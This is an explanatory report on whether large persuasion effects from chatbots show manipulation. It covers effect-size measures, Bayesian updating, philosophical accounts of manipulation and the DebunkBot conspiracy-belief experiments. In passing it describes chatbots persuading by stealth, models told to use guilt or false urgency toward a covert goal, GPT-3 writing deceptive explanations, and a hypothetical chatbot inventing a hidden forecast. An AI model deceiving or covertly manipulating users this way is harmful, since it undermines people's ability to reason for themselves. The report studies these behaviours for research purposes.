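# Why a large persuasive effect does not show that an AI manipulated people

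## What persuasion experiments measure and what manipulation means

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to change what people believe, prefer or do. Researchers study it mainly through randomised experiments in which volunteers report their opinions before and after talking to a chatbot. Manipulation is an older subject, studied mostly by moral philosophers, who ask which ways of influencing people leave them able to make up their own minds. The two subjects are now often discussed together, because people who hear that a chatbot changed someone's mind want to know whether it did so fairly.

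Writers often switch between persuasion and manipulation without saying so. *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about things I strongly believe* (Caddy, 2026), a TechRadar feature on how persuasive chatbots are, opens with a picture of a hand working a puppet, and the picture's text description includes the words "representing manipulation". A stock photograph is weak evidence, but careful research also mixes the terms. The abstract of *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, refers to "manipulative success". A footnote gives the same measure a more exact name, "persuasive efficacy", because the measure records whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour after a conversation, and ordinary persuasion may have caused some of those changes. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, says in *AI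 is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that people "often and easily" conflate persuasion and manipulation.

### The standard experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot can win people over to a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. She asks each participant to rate their support from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns the participants to two groups by chance. The treatment group talks with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for the charge; the control group talks with a chatbot for just as long about something irrelevant, such as keeping pets. Everyone rates the charge again, and the researcher subtracts:

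persuasive effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the treatment group's average ratings before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's. The persuasive effect is the difference in belief, attitude or behaviour that experimenters attribute to a persuasive message or conversation. It estimates the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is the rating a person would give after the persuasive conversation, Y(0) is the rating the same person would give without it, and E is the average over everyone. Nobody can observe both ratings in one person, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the control group's change can stand in for the change the treatment group would have shown without the conversation.

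People's ratings also change for reasons other than persuasion. News breaks between the two ratings, or the first question sets someone thinking. Those who gave an unusually high or low first answer tend to drift back towards their normal one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Some participants may warm to a machine that chats with them politely. A control conversation exposes its group to the same influences, so subtracting that group's change from the persuasion group's removes their effect. The remaining difference comes from what is specific to the persuasive conversation, including its arguments, its tone, any flattery or falsehood in it, and the participants' guess that the researchers hope their ratings will rise.

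What a persuasive effect measures also depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group a set of cards to turn over, chosen to favour one side, instead of a conversation. Their effect is therefore the difference between a conversation of at least five exchanges and one-sided reading, which is smaller than the difference between the conversation and nothing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, so its effect is how much more persuasive the AI was than skilled people.

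### Points, standard deviations and odds

The size of the difference is called the effect size, and researchers report it in several units. Suppose the congestion-charge experiment has 100 people in each group. The treatment group's average rises from 40 to 52, and the control group's rises from 40 to 42. The persuasive effect is 12 minus 2, or 10 points.

Ten points mean more where people mostly agree than where their opinions lie far apart, and scales differ from study to study. Researchers therefore often divide by the standard deviation s, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average:

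d = persuasive effect ÷ s

If s is 25, then d = 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4. Some researchers divide by the spread of the changes instead. If that spread were 20, the same ten points would give 0.5. Readers comparing two studies therefore have to check which spread each one used. The measure g multiplies d by a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. With 200 people the correction is 0.996, so g and d agree to two decimal places.

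For a yes-or-no outcome the usual measure is the odds ratio. Say the researcher ends by offering everyone a petition for the charge, and 30 of the treatment group sign it against 20 of the control group. With p and q as the two shares:

odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)] = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 1.71

The chatbot made people 50% more likely to sign (30% against 20%), an increase of ten percentage points. Readers easily mistake the 71% increase in the odds of signing for a 71% increase in the likelihood.

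Published studies report effects in all these forms. Simon describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, with more than 42,000 participants, in which conversations moved political attitudes by about 10 points on average compared with a control group. He likens this to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports election experiments in which chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and about one in 25 American respondents switched the vote they said they would cast. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI system was nearly three times as effective as the professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

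*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the results of one field experiment in two units. Kalla assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that argued by stealth against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was about eleven times as large in standard deviations and about twenty times as large in percentage points. The ratios differ because the yes-or-no question counts only people who switched answers. Neither unit measures how the chatbot changed people's views.

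### What manipulation means

In the methods section of a psychology paper, "manipulation" is a morally neutral term for whatever the researcher varies on purpose. In the congestion-charge experiment, the manipulation is the topic of the conversation, and a "manipulation check" is a question that tests whether participants noticed it. A psychologist who writes that the manipulation raised support by ten points is therefore not accusing anyone of manipulating the participants.

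This report is about manipulation in the moral sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with Irving, who has tried and failed to win Tonya over with reasons. Without using force, he can still charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or lead her to doubt her own judgement. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulation. They lie between coercion and rational persuasion, which is changing someone's mind by giving relevant reasons and evidence that the person can weigh and reject.

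*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) does not count a sound argument as rational persuasion if it is in a language or jargon the listener cannot follow. An argument fitted to the listener still qualifies, as when someone with a history of burnout hears reasons to take a break from work. Rational persuasion can also lead to a bad result. For example, a person may have excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and not know about the child's allergy. The paper uses "persuasion" on its own to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, whereas Simon uses the word only for giving reasons. Some of the confusion surely comes from this difference, since the persuasive effect an experimenter measures is persuasion in the broader sense.

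Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that an influence is manipulative when it is hidden, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This definition fits subliminal messages and the framing of a choice, as when a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate and leaves out the 10% death rate. It doesn't fit guilt trips and peer pressure well, because they are hard for the target to miss. Some philosophers reply that what is hidden is the manipulator's intention, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the intention.

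In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle described manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it does not suit the situation. The standard example is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless suspicion. Philosophers who hold this kind of view disagree about who sets the standard. Suppose a salesman praises a car for a feature he believes it lacks, but the car does have it. He manipulates the buyer if the standard is his own view of the facts, but not if it is the facts themselves. Critics object that nagging and emotional blackmail can be manipulative without causing any faulty belief, desire or emotion. Noggle's Mistake Account (2025) is meant to cover these cases. It defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and it counts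 giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement as a mistake.

El-Sayed and colleagues define rationally persuasive and manipulative output from AI systems with the same first clause: both are likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does this with facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They also list the mechanisms involved and the model features that contribute to them, such as flattery, false claims of expertise, fearmongering and cherry-picking. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

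Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, and a few, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture it. The choice of definition can change whether a chatbot counts as manipulative. Suppose a chatbot announces that it wants a donation, then plays on the user's guilt about something unrelated. It hides nothing, so it does not manipulate on the hidden-influence account, but it does on Noggle's, because the guilt does not suit the occasion. Kalla's stealth chatbot can count as manipulative on the hidden-influence account but not on Noggle's. If participants could not easily have noticed the steering, it was hidden influence however good the arguments were. On Noggle's account, whether it manipulated them depends on whether those arguments left them with false beliefs or misplaced emotions.

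The philosopher does not need to know how far anyone's rating moved in either case. Some definitions cover failed attempts and others require that the influence have some effect, but none specifies how large the effect must be. Legal definitions may add a condition about harm, which a change in rating does not measure. Most of the accounts agree that manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by getting around or impairing their reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Open pressure is a borderline case.

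### Process measures and outcome measures

An experimenter who takes that core seriously needs two kinds of data. An outcome measure records what changed in the person, such as a belief rating or a donation. A process measure records how the chatbot influenced them, such as the accuracy of its claims or the tactics it used. The election researchers in the Vanguard report had both. They measured the shift in points and found that the chatbots' most common tactic was to be polite and provide evidence. Most of the claims were accurate, according to fact-checks.

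Akbulut and colleagues measured process and outcome separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health. They measured the process by counting manipulative cues, the tactics that coders look for in a model's messages, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. They counted these cues under two sets of instructions. One told the model to use specific cues in pursuit of a covert goal. The other gave it the covert goal without directing it to use the cues, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. They measured the outcome by the change in the 0–100 rating, and then asked participants to make a commitment in principle and another involving money.

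These measures reflect two kinds of harm, process harm and outcome harm. On this view, manipulation always does process harm, because it works against a person's ability to deliberate, even when it doesn't change what they believe or do. Outcome harm occurs only when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person who adopts it. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm, as in the example of the meal and the allergy.

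Most research on AI persuasion has focused on outcomes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction, and measures it by its effect on people. The survey includes only studies that report a human outcome and excludes those that score only the text. This rule is sensible for a survey of persuasiveness, but a study can meet all the criteria without measuring how the persuasion happened.

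## Why a large effect does not show manipulation

Readers of a study that measures only outcomes can still come away with a conclusion about process. The step appears in so many words in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk analysis of leading AI models: "A significant opinion shift indicates successful persuasion and manipulation." In its experiment on reversing attitudes, six models succeeded between 82.2% and 98.8% of the time, and the results table marks lower rates as better. An analyst who worries about what people could do with a persuasive model has reason to prefer lower rates. But anyone who reads 98.8% as a rate of manipulation is arguing like this:

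1. People who talked with the chatbot changed their minds a great deal.
2. People change their minds that much only when somebody manipulates them.
3. So the chatbot manipulated them.

Writers who make this argument usually leave out the second premise, presumably because it implies that nobody has ever given up a firm opinion for good reasons. The usual definitions of manipulation don't support it either, because they set no minimum size for the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets none in its definition, and notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. For Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion succeeds only when the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. Evidence that does so can still be strong enough to change a firm opinion.

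### An honest conversation that moves someone 60 points

A shopkeeper is 80% sure that a congestion charge would cut the takings of shops in her city. Put as odds, her belief is 4 to 1, because she thinks the claim four times as likely to be true as false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says that for each new piece of evidence she should multiply those odds by

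P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

A chatbot accurately tells her that shop takings held steady in the only four cities that have tried a similar charge. She thinks steady takings are half as likely if charges hurt shops as if they don't, so each city's result halves her odds that charges hurt shops.

| Reports heard | Odds that the charge would cut takings | Belief |
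|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

She has moved 60 points, six times the average effect in the study of 42,000 people that Simon describes, and the chatbot has only told her relevant facts. The calculation requires the four reports to be independent, meaning that each is just as strong as evidence whether or not she has heard the others. If all four came from one consultancy using the same faulty method, they would provide little more evidence than a single report, and she should have stopped near 67%.

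Another chatbot tells one of her customers that the council is hiding a forecast that a third of the city's shops will close. No such forecast exists. The customer only half believes the story, and his confidence that the charge would cut takings rises from 50% to 55%. The chatbot still manipulated him, because it deceived him. If effect size measured manipulation, the honest chatbot would count as twelve times as manipulative as this one.

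### Effect size as a diagnostic test

The shopkeeper's case refutes the claim that only manipulation produces large effects. There is a more modest claim, that large effects are more common when a chatbot manipulates people than when it argues honestly. If so, a large effect is some evidence of manipulation, much as a positive result on a medical test is some evidence of a disease. How much evidence it provides depends on a comparison of two probabilities:

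posterior odds of manipulation = prior odds × P(large effect given manipulation) ÷ P(large effect given honest argument)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 persuasive chatbots manipulate people and 80 argue honestly. Half of the manipulators have a large effect, and so do 40% of the honest ones. That makes 10 manipulators and 32 honest chatbots with large effects. If a researcher finds that a chatbot has a large effect, the probability that it is manipulative is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%, up from 20% before the experiment.

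The next table keeps the starting probability at 20% and changes the other two numbers, which are also invented.

| Manipulators with a large effect | Honest chatbots with a large effect | Likelihood ratio | Probability of manipulation after a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 11% |

In the last row, a large effect is evidence against manipulation, which could happen if listeners often noticed pressure or trickery and resisted it. A small effect is also weak evidence. In the first row, it lowers the probability of manipulation only from 20% to 17%.

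Nobody has measured this ratio for chatbots in general, but there is evidence about its two parts. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, reviewed two large experiments on political persuasion and concluded that evidence and argument accounted for most of the effect. If he is right, honest argument can produce effects as large as the ones that worry people, so the denominator is not small. The numerator is not reliably larger, since Akbulut and colleagues found that telling a model to use manipulative tactics often made no difference to outcomes.

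One experiment, however, found deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated how far they believed true and false news headlines before and after reading explanations by GPT-3, an early large language model. To produce the deceptive explanations, the model completed "This is true because..." for false headlines and "This is false because..." for true ones. Liars do have an advantage here, because they can invent whatever reason would be most convincing. But the participants read short texts and could not ask the model to back up its reasons, as they could in a conversation.

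The ratio also depends on the subject. When the evidence strongly favors one side and many people have not heard it, honest argument can change their views a lot, so a large effect is only weak evidence of manipulation. A 40-point change would be more surprising on a matter of taste or a question where the evidence is evenly balanced. To use effect size as a test for manipulation, a researcher therefore has to estimate how far honest argument would move the same people on the same question.

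### What should happen to the average belief

One such estimate comes from probability theory. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chatbot argues for or against a claim, and the listener knows which side it has. Suppose she is also calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims she considers 80% likely are true, and that she judges correctly how often a chatbot can find a strong argument for a true claim and for a false one. Then her belief will sometimes rise and sometimes fall, but averaged over many such conversations, it will be the same afterward as before.

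The proof is short. Say that the chatbot's argument turns out to be either strong or weak. Then

P(strong) × P(claim given strong) + P(weak) × P(claim given weak) = P(claim)

because the two products are the probabilities that the claim is true and the argument strong, and that the claim is true and the argument weak. Together they cover every way in which the claim can be true. The left side is the listener's average belief afterwards and the right side is her belief beforehand. The coin toss matters because it has nothing to do with the truth, so learning the chatbot's side should not change her belief. If the chatbot had chosen the side with the better evidence, its choice would itself be evidence.

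Rational people cannot expect new information to move their beliefs, on average, in any particular direction (Kartik, Lee and Suen 2019, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*). Economists call this the martingale property of beliefs. If someone knew that tomorrow's conversation would make her more confident, she should already be more confident today.

An example with invented numbers shows how the listener's average belief stays the same. She thinks it 50% likely that the congestion charge would cut takings, and she knows that the coin has set the chatbot to argue that it would. She expects a strong argument 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, since a capable advocate can often argue well for a false claim. Overall, she expects one 60% of the time. A strong argument raises her belief to 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 67%. A weak one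 lowers it to 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25%. Her average belief afterwards is 0.60 × 67% + 0.40 × 25%, or 50%.

Many listeners would miss the fall to 25%, because a weak argument for a claim sounds like a small point in its favour. But a speaker who wanted to persuade and had a better argument would have used it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) formally models this reasoning. In the model, the speaker's goal of persuading can vary in strength, and a listener who suspects such a goal discounts the argument, sometimes so heavily that it makes them believe the claim less.

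Now suppose another listener responds to a strong argument just as she does, but ignores a weak one and stays at 50%. His average after hearing the case for the claim is 0.60 × 67% + 0.40 × 50%, or 60%. If the coin lands the other way and the odds of a strong argument are mirrored, his average is 40%. A researcher comparing the two groups would report a difference of 20 points, even if the chatbot never lied.

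### Why beliefs follow the assigned side

When people in an experiment move systematically towards whichever side the chatbot argues for, at least one of the conditions has failed. They may have begun miscalibrated, not known which side the chatbot was arguing for, or not discounted for hearing only one side. The result is also an average over many claims. On any single claim, the facts may favour one side and move everyone who hears them that way.

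People can be miscalibrated about a claim or about the arguments they hear. Kartik and colleagues prove a theorem about two people, Anne and Bob, who begin with different beliefs about a yes-or-no claim but agree on how likely each piece of evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. Anne expects new evidence, on average, to leave Bob's belief somewhere between their two starting points. If Anne's belief is correct, Bob will on average move towards it or stay where he is. This holds whichever side the evidence comes from, so a wrong starting belief about the claim would move both groups of listeners in the same direction. When each group moves towards its own assigned side, people must also have misjudged the arguments, perhaps by underestimating how good a case the chatbot could make for anything.

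There is good evidence that people fail to discount one-sided arguments even when they are told the arguments are one-sided. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students the background to legal disputes and, usually, the arguments of one side. The students had to predict how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. They were told repeatedly that the jurors had more information and that chance had decided which side each student saw.

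In a version with actors playing the lawyers on video, students who heard only the plaintiff's case predicted an average of 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, those who heard only the defendant's predicted 7.7, and those who heard both predicted 9.9. Across the experiments, students given one side were also more confident than those given both, though generally less accurate. In the last experiment, half of the students first rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be, and this shrank the gap between the plaintiff-only and defendant-only groups from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students could allow for the missing side, but mostly didn't think to do it unprompted.

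*What You See Is All There Is*, an experimental study in economics, found the same habit: a substantial fraction of participants used only the information in front of them, and for many the missing information did not come to mind. But people do not always ignore where their information comes from. *Under the Influence* (2026), which is mainly about how wary AI models are of persuasion, cites research in which an ideal Bayesian model best described how people allow for an adviser's motives. Perhaps people are better at considering what a speaker wants than at imagining the arguments the speaker left out.

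Kevin Dorst thinks that predictable shifts in belief can be rational. For example, he could predict that reading Steven Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that reading Thomas Piketty would make him less so. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, responds to his view. According to *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*, on the same forum, people's beliefs often change in predictable ways, and rational models of polarisation must account for this. If Dorst is right, a systematic shift shows even less about manipulation.

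Even if he is wrong, the three explanations don't establish manipulation. Honest argument is meant to correct beliefs that don't fit the facts. People may not know which side a chatbot is on because someone concealed it, which would count as manipulation on the hidden-influence account. But they may also not know because the researchers never mentioned it or because the participants skipped the instructions, and the ratings could look the same in each case. People may also fail to discount what an advocate says, and a barrister who argues truthfully for her client benefits from this every day. An advocate who sets out to exploit that failure is harder to defend, since El-Sayed and colleagues count exploiting cognitive biases as manipulation, but evidence of this would have to come from the instructions or the transcript.

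### A truthful prosecutor and a rational judge

A sender can change people's decisions greatly even when none of these mistakes occurs. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) reviews five reasons why a rational person might listen to someone they know is trying to persuade them. For example, the two may share interests, the claims may be verifiable, or the sender may be able to commit in advance to how he will gather and report information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much such a commitment can influence decisions.

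In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law makes him report the full result. The judge knows all this, including that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get a conviction.

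Imagine 100 such defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly puts the probability of guilt at 50%. The model assumes that she convicts at exactly even odds, but the prosecutor could push the probability above 50% by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people. So she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

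Her average belief in guilt is still 30%, because she is certain of innocence in 40 cases and thinks guilt is 50% likely in the other 60. But she now convicts in 60 cases instead of none. A researcher who measured her average belief on a 0–100 scale would find no persuasive effect, while one who counted verdicts would find an effect of 60 percentage points.

By the core definition, the prosecutor has not manipulated the judge, although Kamenica and Gentzkow write in passing of a sender's "intent of manipulating her action". He told her nothing false and hid nothing about his method, and every belief she formed was correct. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, and now 30 innocent people go to prison. That is a reason to object to who controls the investigation, but it does not show that anything went wrong with her reasoning.

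Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender facing a rational receiver gains at least as much in their truthful setting as in any other form of communication, including those that allow lying. So a lying prosecutor could win no more than 60 convictions from this judge. Real listeners are less careful, and a chatbot's users rarely know how it chose its facts, whereas the judge knows how the prosecutor designed his tests. But a truthful chatbot that chooses which facts to mention still has some of the prosecutor's power to persuade.

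### When size is a warning sign

One argument for treating a large effect as a warning is that a shift larger than the evidence warrants is suspicious. Suppose the shopkeeper had finished at 5% instead of 20%. Her odds would be 1 to 19, but the four reports support only 1 to 4, so something other than the evidence must account for the difference. It could be flattery, pressure, or her own error, such as counting the same report twice. That is a good reason to read the transcript. But a researcher cannot tell from the size of the shift alone whether it exceeds what the evidence warrants.

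The average-belief result partly solves this problem, because it limits how often large changes can happen. A calibrated listener who starts at 80% can fall to 20% or lower at most one time in four. If she fell that far more often, her average would drop below 80% even if she became completely certain in all the remaining cases. So if most people who start at 80% finish at 20%, across many different claims, their 80% was too high or they gave the arguments too much weight.

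Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the same idea into a statistical test. For a belief p, they define uncertainty as p × (1 − p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. A rational person's movement must on average equal the reduction in her uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds without becoming surer are probably making mistakes. We can run the test without knowing what the right belief was. The shopkeeper passes easily, since her four steps add up to a movement of about 0.09, while a rational person who starts at 80% and eventually learns the truth moves 0.16 on average.

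Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events and found that the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. These people weren't talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. People can produce such an excess by overreacting to news or by giving too little weight to what they believed before. Excess movement is therefore a sign of faulty reasoning, which manipulation may have caused but often didn't.

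The test also works only with beliefs stated as probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that if someone reports only her changing estimate of a quantity, such as next quarter's inflation, no pattern of changes is too large to be rational, because the quantity might range very widely. Many persuasion experiments ask how strongly people support a policy. That rating depends on people's values as well as the facts, and there is no agreed way to calculate how far an argument should move it.

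The next argument is that successful manipulation requires some effect. This is true by definition, though a failed attempt would still count as manipulation under the core definition. An average effect near zero does not rule out successful manipulation, because a few people may have changed a lot. Successful honest persuasion also requires an effect, so a large effect does not show that manipulation occurred.

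The argument from harm is the strongest of the three. A system that can hardly change anyone's mind cannot do much damage by persuasion, whatever tactics it uses, so the size of its effect limits the harm it could do that way. This limit is only rough, because effects might build up over many conversations and the average effect is a poor guide to the effect on the person who is easiest to sway.

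Effects outside the laboratory may also be smaller. Simon argues that the hard part is getting people's attention. If a conversation moves people ten points but reaches one voter in a hundred, it moves the electorate by a tenth of a point. However, he also reports an estimate that language models persuade voters for $48 to $75 each, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign with a fixed budget could therefore persuade more voters by using language models.

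A large effect is therefore a good reason to test a system further and to ask who controls it, because they could use the same ability dishonestly. The effect shows that the system can change people's opinions, but not that it would change them as much with false claims as with true ones. Stafford expects that it would not for long, because participants come to these experiments ready to trust the chatbot, and he thinks people would stop trusting models that spread lies.

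## Chatbots that reduce conspiracy beliefs

For a long time, most researchers who studied conspiracy theories doubted that a short argument could change a committed believer's mind. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, had found that corrections usually help a little and often fail with the people most attached to a theory. Psychologists explained this by arguing that conspiracy beliefs grow out of distrust or signal loyalty to a group, so evidence against them doesn't address why people hold them. People who accept that explanation are likely to suspect a trick when they hear that a chatbot changed believers' minds in eight minutes.

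*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), published in *Science*, reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The effects in its two experiments were d = 0.79 and d = 1.15, unusually large for an attempt to correct a conspiracy belief. If large effects pointed to manipulation, there should be signs of it in these experiments. Researchers have since investigated why the conversations worked, and their findings can be used to check for such signs.

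### The 2024 experiments

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model condensed each answer into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The treatment group then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, while the control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. The debunking conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Afterward, both groups rated their statements again.

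Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) print the chatbot's one-paragraph instructions in full in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. The model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and its goal was to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory, using the users' own reasoning and simple language.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe one exchange in *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovenian printing of their essay for MIT Technology Review. People who reject the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 often point out that burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agreed, but added that, according to the American Institute of Steel Construction, the fuel burns hot enough to reduce steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to bring down one of the towers. El-Sayed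 and colleagues would surely count this reply as rational persuasion, because it accepts what is right in the objection, adds the fact that the objection leaves out, and names a source that the reader can look up.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to about 64 on the belief scale. About a quarter of the participants no longer believed their theory after the conversation. When the researchers asked again two months later, the drop in belief was the same size. This counts against the idea that participants had only reported less belief to please the experimenters. It does not show whether the persuasion was honest, since the effects of deception can also last two months.

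The conversations also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed. This effect is harder to attribute to evidence, because participants had heard none about those theories. Some may have learned a general lesson about how such theories go wrong, while others may just have become more inclined to dismiss anything that sounded like a conspiracy. Some of the conspiracies covered in the 2024 article really happened, and the conversations did not reduce belief in those. If the conversations had made people dismiss conspiracies indiscriminately, belief in the true ones should have fallen too.

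A professional fact-checker also assessed claims the chatbot had made and rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* briefing on the study. Claim accuracy, the share of a model's factual claims that a fact-check finds true, is the study's most direct evidence about manipulation.

In 2026, Science attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the editors look into it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. The authors sent Science a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Their corrected archive, dated September 2026, lists 748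 screened participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, a total of 2,094 compared with 2,190 in the original article.

The assurance about the results comes from the paper's own authors, but others have found the effect too. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The effect also doesn't depend on a single company's model. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand announced an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced antisemitic conspiracy beliefs among 1,224 American adults who held them.

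### Removing one ingredient at a time

A conversation with DebunkBot, as the researchers called their chatbot, is full of facts, but it is also long, courteous and tailored to the individual, and it comes from a machine that people may think is impartial. Any of these features might change someone's mind, and comparing the conversation only with a chat about pets does not show which ones matter. One way to find out is an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient of a treatment to see how much the effect shrinks.

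An ablation is more informative when the effect collapses than when it survives. If the effect collapses, the removed ingredient, or something removed with it, contributed to it. If the effect survives, the ingredient was not necessary, but it may still have contributed when it was present, because the remaining ingredients can be enough to produce the effect without it.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) applied the method to their own chatbot. In the first of two studies, 1,290 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory talked with a version of GPT-4 under one of eight conditions. The baseline closely copied the 2024 treatment, and the other seven each changed one feature.

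| Condition | What the researchers changed | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the chatbot to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | Told the chatbot to be as short as possible while still persuasive | 137 | 13.8 |
| Overt | Told participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
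| Adversarial | Presented the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | Left the participant's own evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No Facts | Told the chatbot to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Several of these conditions test a possible objection to the 2024 study. In that study, the researchers told participants they would be talking to a neutral AI, but instructed the AI to change their minds. This looks manipulative on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's hidden-influence account, even if participants could probably guess the chatbot's aim from its first reply. In the Overt condition, participants knew the aim beforehand and their belief still fell by 9.1 points, so the concealment was not necessary for a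 large effect.

The effect also does not seem to depend on burying people in more detail than they can answer. The Concise chatbot wrote 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 for the baseline chatbot, and made about a third fewer factual claims, with no sign of a smaller effect. The Adversarial condition tested whether belief falls only when the exchange does not feel like a contest. The Abstracted Summary and Belief-First conditions checked that the fall was not caused by how the researchers measured belief.

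Only the No Facts condition was clearly less effective than the baseline. In that condition, the chatbot still told participants their theory was false but could not say why. Of the participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the baseline.

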